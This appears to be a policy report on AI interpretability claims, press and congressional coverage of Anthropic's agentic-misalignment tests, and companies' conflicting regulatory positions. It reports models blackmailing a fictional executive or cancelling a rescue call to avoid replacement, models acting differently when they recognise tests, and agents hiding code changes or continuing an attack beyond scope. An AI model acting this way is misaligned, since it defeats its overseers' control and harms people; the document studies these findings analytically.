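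This is the closest the three demonstrations come to progress on alignment itself, because the researchers improved a model's behaviour and could largely explain why. In a second test, which measured deception in role-play, the improvement was larger, but removing the patterns reversed only part of it. Both tests were small, and another AI model scored them. The researchers do not yet know how widely the technique works.

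They also wrote that they did "not feel comfortable" claiming that watching the J-space is sufficient for monitoring alignment, because of the J-lens's limitations. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to human readers. Bad behavior that training had made automatic might also bypass the J-space, as fluent writing does.

Outsiders could check this work more easily than the 2024 demonstration, which used a proprietary model whose size Anthropic did not disclose. This time the company released code and published reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found the evidence for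 some kind of internal working memory overwhelming but was less sure of the paper's finer details.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what an auditor should look into. He also expects many false positives, doubts it will reliably flag everything important, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He added that basically no existing interpretability technique is that dependable. Anthropic chose its reviewers, but Nanda works for a competitor and repeated the experiments himself, so his support for the main finding is strong evidence.

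Some of the public discussion was about consciousness instead. The law firm Paul, Weiss titled a podcast episode *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* Anthropic had invited this discussion by building the paper around a theory of consciousness, though it stated that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* agreed, and added that the experiments do not show that Claude cannot have them. An official who remembered mainly this debate would have missed the more useful point that the researchers did not consider their tool sufficient for checking alignment.

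The figures from the three demonstrations measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The 65% is how much of one layer's activity the features could rebuild, the quarter is how often researchers were satisfied with an explanation, and the 10% is an upper limit on the size of the J-space. None of them measures the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

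### The claim that researchers had "resolved" the problem

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies but does not develop frontier models, in effect told two governments that this share was 100%. In a letter to President Biden, posted publicly in early November, the firm argued that although safety advocates often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring "the integrity of open-source code models". The firm later submitted the same passage to the UK Parliament.

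The claim was false, and it is still false after three more years of research. The reference to open-source models may have made it sound more plausible, since anyone can download such a model and inspect the billions of numbers in it. But people can inspect those numbers without understanding what they mean.

If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects the responses. Both authors are fierce critics of the AI industry, but researchers inside it agreed with them in this case. Nanda said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people do not understand how neural networks work.

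An investor wrote the letter, but its signatories included a senior figure at a frontier developer, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. The economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack also signed. Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim at a bipartisan Senate forum, also admitted when pressed that it was untrue.

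In an online discussion in May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that interpretability researchers share some of the responsibility when officials come to believe that interpretability is solved or certain to be. He expected that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", from Anthropic's new paper, contributed to that belief. He wanted researchers to write defensively to make their results harder to misuse, though he recognised that this would take extra effort.

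Others in the discussion replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done. One cited the paper's admission that its measurements might not capture what the researchers cared about. Chris Olah, one of its authors, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead, although he also said the one that had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock". Another participant thought Andreessen Horowitz had lied rather than been misled by Anthropic's publicity. Casper accepted that Olah and his colleagues described the remaining work well, but maintained that bold claims could still mislead people who never read that far.

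The order of events helps to settle part of this dispute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic reports finding features in a very small "toy" model with one layer |
| November 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz publishes its letter to President Biden |
| Later in 2023 | The firm makes the same claim to the UK Parliament |
| May 2024 | Anthropic publishes its Claude 3 Sonnet results; Casper and others debate responsibility |
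| By June 2024 | Carmack and Casado concede that the claim was false |

The Claude 3 Sonnet paper and Golden Gate Claude cannot have caused the claim, because they appeared about six months after it. The toy-model result came out shortly before the letter, so its publicity could have contributed, but the disputed passage does not name any research. Even read generously, that result could not support the claim, since nobody had yet shown that the method worked on a model the size of Claude. Carmack's explanation also suggests that at least one signatory had not considered the evidence.

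The firm and the people who signed the letter are therefore responsible for the false statement. Carmack's explanation suggests he was careless, and the concessions do not establish whether the firm knew at the time that the claim was untrue. Casper's broader argument could still be right about officials who came across the later demonstrations, especially those who saw only a title or headline.

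The correction also reached fewer policymakers than the claim did. Researchers publicly rebutted the claim, and two of the people behind it conceded that it was wrong. But according to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have told either government about the error.

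## How does press coverage change a company's safety findings?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened in a test to reveal an engineer's affair unless he called off plans to replace it. The finding reached Congress in less than five weeks. News organisations, an Anthropic witness and members of Congress all repeated it, and nearly all made clear that it came from a test. Most left out that the researchers had deliberately given the model no acceptable way to protect its goals, which greatly affects what the result means.

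### How the test worked

Anthropic first described the test in the model's system card. In June it published a fuller account, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

The researchers told each model that it was "Alex", an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company. In the main version, they instructed it to serve American interests. Alex read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal and that a new executive called Kyle would replace Alex the same day with a system that had the opposite goals. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each model and counted how often it blackmailed him.

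They also ran a version with no conflict over goals, in which Alex had no assigned goal and the new system was simply better at the job. These are some of the blackmail rates:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
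| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, no model resorted to blackmail. This is good evidence that the two conditions caused the behaviour, but their effects varied by model. When faced with only the threat of replacement, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail almost as often as when it faced both conditions, whereas GPT-4.1 stopped. A headline about an AI trying to save itself therefore describes Opus 4 much better than GPT-4.1.

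The rates are high partly because of how the researchers built the scenario. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, adding hints that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. The 96% figure comes from a situation designed to produce blackmail, and nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary offices.

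Anthropic said openly that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, and that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. It also raised the possibility of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because stories rarely mention such a detail without a reason.

However, some of the emphasis on alarming results began with Anthropic. The first chart in its post shows only five models, with an average blackmail rate of 86%. The average for all 16 is 62%, and readers learn only much further down that four of them had rates of 15% or less.

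### Which qualifications survived

In May, the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered the system card. Axios retold the story in June in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on how little developers understand their models, while the Senate was considering limits on state AI laws. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the test in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), prepared for a House hearing on 25 June. At the hearing, two members asked him about Anthropic's results (U.S. Congress, 2025).

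| Account | Makes clear it was a test? | Says the model had no acceptable alternative? | Says models preferred ethical means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, May | Yes | No | Partly: it began with "less drastic efforts" |
| Axios, June column | Yes | No | No |
| Clark's testimony | Yes | No, but he called the situation "extreme" | No |
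| Representative Neal Dunn | Yes | No | No |
| Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, on a lethal version | Yes | No | No |

The qualifications missing from the other accounts were available from the start, since the BBC reported them from the system card. Including them would have taken only a sentence or two.

Headlines left out more qualifications than the articles did. The BBC's headline included none of the three, although its article kept them all. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, could describe a real engineer, and only the summary below it explains that the test was fictional. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model "isn't afraid to use" blackmail, and then explained that the emails were fabricated. In June, Fortune (2025) did report that Anthropic had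 limited the models' choices.

Some coverage also presented the models as having motives. VentureBeat wrote that they "deliberately chose harmful actions". The idea came from Anthropic, which defined agentic misalignment as models "independently and intentionally" choosing harm. Its evidence was the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. Some called blackmail unethical in that reasoning and then did it anyway. However, Anthropic warned in the same post that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a model's behaviour. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's claim about intention accurately, but Anthropic's evidence could not fully support it.

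The Axios column went further, telling readers that Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious". This is partly right, because Anthropic could not trace the blackmail through the model's internal computations. But experiments the company published later that month identified two conditions that triggered the behaviour, and without them it disappeared. An official who believed the column would have missed this finding, the most useful part of the research.

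### Whom the journalists quoted

Developers supplied most of the material in the coverage. The table lists the main sources in four articles, including a September 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column that Axios published just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Article | Developers and their staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, May 2025 | Anthropic's system card; an Anthropic researcher's post on X | Unnamed "experts" |
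| Axios, May 2025 | The system card; Dario Amodei; Jan Leike, who heads Anthropic's safety work | Apollo Research, quoted from the system card |
| Axios column, June 2025 | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, a statement from Anthropic, and ChatGPT | A paper from Apple; *AI 2027*, a forecast whose authors include former OpenAI employees |
| Axios column, September 2026 | Altman, Brockman, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, and descriptions of research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation; an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack |

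These four articles illustrate some ways in which coverage can depend on companies, though they are too few to show how journalists source AI news in general. In May 2025, for instance, Axios reported independent criticism from Apollo, which had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4. But Apollo's advice came from a document that Anthropic published, and Axios might not have known about it if Anthropic had left it out.

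Axios's June 2025 column deliberately relied on developers to show "in their own words" that the leaders of the largest AI companies agree that their models are a black box. This was a reasonable way to establish that the companies admit it, but a poor way to find out what the blackmail test showed, because no independent researcher commented on the test's design. Axios also asked ChatGPT to explain how language models work and had someone at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirm the answer.

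By September 2026, outsiders were contributing more. Mallen explained to Axios why developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours the way programmers design ordinary software. The outside investigators acknowledged that they had to leave much of their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" because there was so much evidence. Most of the column's account of interpretability still came from the companies doing it, including Google DeepMind's description of its tools as a "microscope".

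### Does the wording change what people think?

The choice of facts in this kind of coverage may matter more than humanlike language, which critics often object to. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of humanlike language on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about language models or recommendation systems, in either a humanlike version ("how they think and make the decisions they do") or a plainer one ("the mechanisms behind them"). They answered questions about AI before and after reading.

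When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence that the wording made no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the other result was inconclusive. But the changes in wording were mild. The experiment did not compare "went rogue and malicious" with a neutral description of the same event, and it measured only the effects of a single session.

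A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, probably including Anthropic's blackmail post. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the drop in confidence looks strong, with a Bayes factor of 37, meaning that the answers were 37 times more probable if average views had changed than if they had not. The evidence for the change in views about society was much stronger. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, so part of the drop in confidence could be due to the questions. Still, people can lose confidence in safety tests, which are meant to find problems, after reading about one that found a problem.

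### From the news to Congress

At the hearing, Clark kept two important qualifications, that Anthropic had produced the blackmail in an extreme experimental situation and that nobody had yet seen it in the real world. He then used the result to support his requests for more government testing and tighter chip export controls.

The result supports the request for testing fairly well, because Anthropic found the behaviour only by choosing to look for it. Its support for export controls is much weaker. Clark argued that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. In the main blackmail test, however, China's DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed less often than Claude Opus 4, and another Chinese model, Qwen3, did so only 9% of the time. Clark also told Dunn that Americans "won't know about it" if Chinese models behave this way, although Anthropic had published results for these two models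 the week before. He may have been thinking of future models that Chinese companies do not release, but he did not say so.

Dunn asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. U.S. Congress records that Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly, increasingly in partnership with the government. This does not follow, since publishing a fault does not fix it. Anthropic itself had concluded in a post that current safety training "does not reliably prevent" such behaviour. Clark could have given a better answer by saying that the researchers had to close off every ethical option before the models behaved this way. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months before acting differently. Clark said that developers can build such hidden behaviour into a model and that it is very hard to find. Dunn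 said only after this answer that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Dunn had little to worry about for now, but thought Clark had failed to explain why. He also accused Anthropic of hiding that the situation is worse than the public realises. The exchange with Dunn only weakly supports that accusation, because Anthropic had already published the alarming results that Clark played down.

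Krishnamoorthi asked about a more extreme version of the test, in which the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled it more than half the time. Anthropic described this scenario as "extremely contrived". Krishnamoorthi told the committee that Anthropic had "created an AI named Alex", which chose to save itself and, in effect, kill a human. Alex was a role the researchers assigned to existing models, including some that the public could use. Clark began to explain that these were edge cases and that models "sometimes" acted this way, but Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark agreed.

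Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill that would require highly capable AI to be aligned with human values. He announced it in his opening remarks, before this exchange, and there is no sign that the blackmail result prompted it.

### What a contrived test can establish

The rates from a test this artificial reveal more about the researchers' persistence than about the models. But a contrived test can still disprove a general claim, such as the claim that safety training stops models from blackmailing people. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs. Anthropic argues that such tests can reveal a tendency before it does harm. That is a good reason to run them, provided nobody treats the results as a forecast.

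The models may also have been playing along with an obvious fiction, as research on "performative" misalignment suggests. To examine this, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test, but it is not conclusive, because written reasoning can be misleading.

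Publicity is another possible motive. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called the blackmail one of the most entertaining details in the system card, and Anthropic ended its June post by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But the post also reported that Anthropic's own flagship model tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the highest blackmail rate, which seems unlikely to attract business customers. Anthropic also released its code, so sceptics can rerun the test whatever the company's motives were.

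The test may have captured something more general than blackmail. Axios reported that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue anyway.

### What later models did

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that none ever resorted to blackmail. Anthropic credits the improvement over earlier models to changes in its safety training.

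A rate of zero needs as much context as a rate of 96%. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results on an expanded set of these scenarios because the model often said it recognised them as tests. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent how the model would act in a real emergency. The J-lens experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the same doubt about that model's clean record. The training may have made Claude better behaved, better at recognising a famous test, or both.

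In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested new scenarios in simulated workplaces and found other concerning behaviour, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail, but they occurred in tasks closer to the work that companies already give AI agents.

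## Why do developers give officials conflicting accounts of AI risk?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind said that AI development should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should set its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry but is not a frontier developer, said there was no need for new laws. An official who hears all of them has to work out why they disagree before deciding what to do next. If the companies have seen different evidence, the official can ask them to share it, but more briefings will probably not help if they are defending different businesses.

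### How the positions changed

| Company | 2023 | 2024–2025 | September–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for mandatory safety tests | Gave SB 1047 guarded approval; supported SB 53 | Wants slower development and a law that can block unsafe models |
| OpenAI | Asked for licences for the most capable models | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Wants mandatory national rules and slower development |
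| Google | Demis Hassabis signed a warning about extinction | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended | Hassabis backed a slowdown; Google kept releasing models |
| Meta | Yann LeCun signed a letter playing down the "black box" problem | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Says each company should decide for itself |
| xAI | Elon Musk backed a six-month pause | Musk endorsed SB 1047 | Musk backed a slowdown, then doubted that research would slow |
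| Nvidia | Its chief scientist said the AI genie was out of the bottle | Opposed export controls on chips | Says existing law is enough |

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation twice. Altman supported licences in 2023 but opposed them by 2025. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

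Anthropic has moved towards supporting stronger rules. In July 2025 it welcomed much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and asked for transparency standards and strict export controls. In January 2026 it still considered transparency legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, was describing political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In that essay he argued that governments should have the power to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Three months later he wanted AI development itself to slow.

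In 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for risks to national security. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and expected the industry would need to pay for it.

### What companies did about state laws

Companies' positions on bills are a useful check on what they say about risk, because supporting a law that binds them may hurt their business far more than talking about risk does. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, California was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor that the revised bill's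 benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

SB 53 required much less, mainly disclosure. OpenAI opposed this bill too, while Anthropic supported it. Meta, whose leaders have sounded much less worried than OpenAI's, called it a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature passed it. In 2025, trade groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier safety. Even Jack Clark of Anthropic, the most worried of the companies, criticised it.

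An executive's warnings are therefore a poor guide to how the company will respond to a particular bill. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still think a bill is badly drafted, or prefer one national law. But in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported federal action to override state laws before any national law existed to replace them. Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws because there was no national law to replace them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei still opposed broad federal preemption in November 2026.

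Companies' responses to the European Union's voluntary code of practice matched their rhetoric better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), published on 13 October, is a talk Clark gave in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures rather than a pile of clothes. He said AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His evidence included signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model was more aware of its situation. He also described an agent from 2016 that was supposed to race a boat but drove it in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because that earned a higher score. Clark was optimistic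 that researchers could align AI but also "deeply afraid", and he asked the public to force companies to publish what they know about misaligned systems.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded the next day by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to a company's benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

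A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This overstates the exemption, because the act's duty to report critical safety incidents applies whatever a developer's revenue. However, very few startups can afford to train a model large enough for the act to cover, so SB 53 would be a poor way to hold startups back. Anthropic is also unlikely to have been "principally responsible" for state regulation, since the US Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 and Clark had criticised New York's bill.

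Clark's talk contains some support for Sacks. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best approach was to tell far more people about the industry's worries. He openly hoped for public pressure to regulate. But anyone who sincerely feared AI would hope for the same, so this does not reveal his motive.

Questioning the other side's motives was a weak argument for both sides. Clark himself said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Sacks had made his career investing in startups. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that had invested in it.

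Sacks and Clark were closer on substance than their exchange suggests. In May 2025 Sacks had called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side). In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern, and traced the dispute to different expectations of the technology. Sacks took AI's continued failures at some simple tasks as a sign of gradual progress under human supervision, while Clark expected AI systems to help more and more in building their successors.

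Anthropic's replies to Sacks were much more conciliatory than Clark's talk. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei's statement listed a $200 million defence agreement and Anthropic's praise for the President's plan. It did not mention AI systems escaping human control, so an official who read only that statement would not have learned that Clark, one of the company's founders, was deeply afraid.

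### The call to slow down, September 2026

Several rivals endorsed *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days, but their positions differed. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. He was less concerned than Amodei about antitrust law and did not think companies needed an exemption before they began. Hassabis said that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the process.

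Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address one of Amodei's main concerns, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reason to be careful because they are liable if their products cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to stop, according to AP's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety*. Zuckerberg and Amodei both think a developer should hold back a model that is not ready, but they disagree about whether competition lets companies do this reliably on their own. Liability is a real incentive, but it works only if a court can trace the damage to a company that can pay for it, and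 neither is certain if an AI system spreads across the internet.

After Hassabis endorsed coordinated pacing, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases do not necessarily contradict his position, because he had not backed a unilateral halt and Google may have trained the models before he spoke. Still, they show that his endorsement did not commit Google to much in the short term.

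### Four explanations

WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Sacks, responding to Altman and Amodei, accepted that developers might have evidence he lacked, writing "I don't see what you see in the lab". If different evidence explains the disagreement, companies should move closer together once they see the same results. That explanation fits Amodei and Altman, who both called for a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face, and Huang, who does not run a frontier lab. It fits Meta less well, because Meta trains advanced models and could read the outside investigation of the attack. Musk has suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models. If Meta reviewed Anthropic's models and still saw no need for a joint slowdown, missing evidence would be a poor explanation for their disagreement.

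Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of risk. Huang said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026). Amodei warned in September about a network of hijacked computers causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and both men could be right. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, shares Anthropic's aim of controlling advanced AI but thinks Anthropic adds to the danger by training Claude on ideas about consciousness. An official could ask each executive for the probability of one specific event, such as an AI system taking over a million computers without permission before 2029. Similar answers would suggest that the executives had mostly been talking about different risks.

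Business models explain Nvidia's position fairly well. It sells more chips when companies build faster, and technology stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered a slower expansion. It also wants to sell chips in China, which Amodei has compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as the journalist Derek Thompson noted. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead may want to preserve its position. But rivals behind it also endorsed the call, and a critic could say they wanted time to catch up. If commercial interest explains support from leaders and followers equally well, it doesn't predict much. A company changing its view of the risk after its market position changed, without any new technical results, would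 be better evidence of a commercial motive. Amodei says Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, which counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation.

If political strategy is the main cause, a company's message should change with its audience and with who holds power. OpenAI's record fits this pattern best. Altman asked for licences when Democrats ran the Senate and rejected prior approval when Republicans did. OpenAI called for mandatory rules on the same day that Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents about the Hugging Face attack. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the November 2026 essay on keeping people in control, was also among the backers of a political fund launched in 2025, reportedly with more than $100 million, to promote AI innovation. However, the attack itself could have changed minds at OpenAI, and public statements cannot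 show whether that or strategy was the cause. Records of its lobbyists' private requests during the same weeks would be better evidence. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* suggests another strategy, in which companies propose sweeping policies that Congress is unlikely to pass, which lets them claim later that they warned Washington.

No single explanation fits every company. Anthropic's shift towards stronger rules mostly followed more capable models and serious incidents, as one would expect if evidence drove it. But its commercial position also improved during those years.

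### What agreement and disagreement are worth

The same warning from several companies is weaker evidence if they did not reach it independently. Suppose an executive is three times as likely to call for a slowdown if the danger is serious as if it is not. Calls from three executives who reached that view independently would multiply the odds of serious danger by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If all three were reacting to the same report on the same attack, the figure would be closer to 3. The numbers are illustrative, but the companies are far from independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Developers also use similar tests, which can share the same faults, and they all have a reason to want a joint slowdown, since it would keep each of them from falling behind. Agreement would be more convincing from a company that had checked the evidence with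 its own methods and expected to lose money from the policy.

Companies can sincerely disagree about AI risk. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a company known for worrying about it, and Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Companies can therefore end up with different beliefs that also suit their interests, without anyone deciding to mislead officials. Sincerity doesn't guarantee that a company's policy is wise. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincerely concerned about alignment, but that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

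### How the President chose

President Trump sided with Huang, calling the warnings "a hoax" during a live phone call with him at a conference on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He mainly argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That may be a good reason to accept some risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

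Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's science council, said the proposal looked like regulatory capture. These objections conflict, because rules that could bankrupt the leading companies would not protect them. Sacks also suggested that the companies wanted to slow down because they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. If so, their warnings deserve more weight, since a company fears liability mainly for harm it thinks could happen.

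The President's choice was not entirely final, and fifteen days after the call with Huang he signed the voluntary White House accord. In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar argued after Amodei's November essay that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, which went further than any of the companies had requested.

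## How do incentives shape what companies disclose?

A company can mislead officials about alignment without saying anything false. It can describe its results more favorably than they warrant, or publish some and withhold the rest. Economists have studied both problems since the early 1980s. They call advice that the listener cannot verify "cheap talk", and a separate theory covers evidence that a company can disclose or withhold but cannot fake.

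### Advice that nobody can check

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a theory of what a listener can learn from an expert whose interests differ from the listener's. The expert knows a fact that the listener needs for a decision, and can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel found that the advice becomes less informative as the two sides' interests diverge, and that beyond a certain point the listener learns nothing.

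Suppose a company knows how reliable its alignment method is on a scale from 0 to 100, while an official thinks every score is equally likely. The official wants an accurate estimate, but the company wants her estimate to be 10 points too high, perhaps because that would bring lighter rules. If it claimed a score of 70, she would suspect the true score was 60. The company would expect this and claim 80 instead, so she would subtract more, and soon she would learn nothing from an exact figure.

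She still has reason to believe the company if it says only whether its score is above or below 30. She then estimates the score as the middle of the range, which is 65 if above and 15 if below. A company with a score of exactly 30 would like her to believe its score is 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by picking one message over the other. Companies with higher or lower scores do best by telling the truth.

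The dividing line is 50 minus twice the number of points by which the company wants to inflate the policymaker's estimate. If it wants her estimate to be 20 points too high, the line falls to 10, and nearly every company would give the favourable message. If it wants 25 points or more, no message is credible.

Many of the executives' statements about alignment are vague in this way, such as Amodei's remark that researchers are "on the right track". If a company would say this about both a mediocre method and an excellent one, an official who hears it can rule out only the worst methods. She would learn more from someone whose interests are closer to her own, or from evidence she can check.

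Crawford and Sobel assumed that the listener knows how far the expert's interests differ from hers, and in which direction. Officials dealing with AI developers often know neither.

### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Most businesses want to sound safe. Customers may hesitate to give an AI agent access to their systems if they think it could misbehave, and regulators have less reason to intervene if they believe alignment is going well. In a draft of its S-1 seen by Reuters, Anthropic told investors that building trustworthy AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. It also told them that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Anthropic had earlier said that it devoted 6% of its computing power to safety work. That figure is more useful to officials than these statements, because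 they can ask whether it has gone up.

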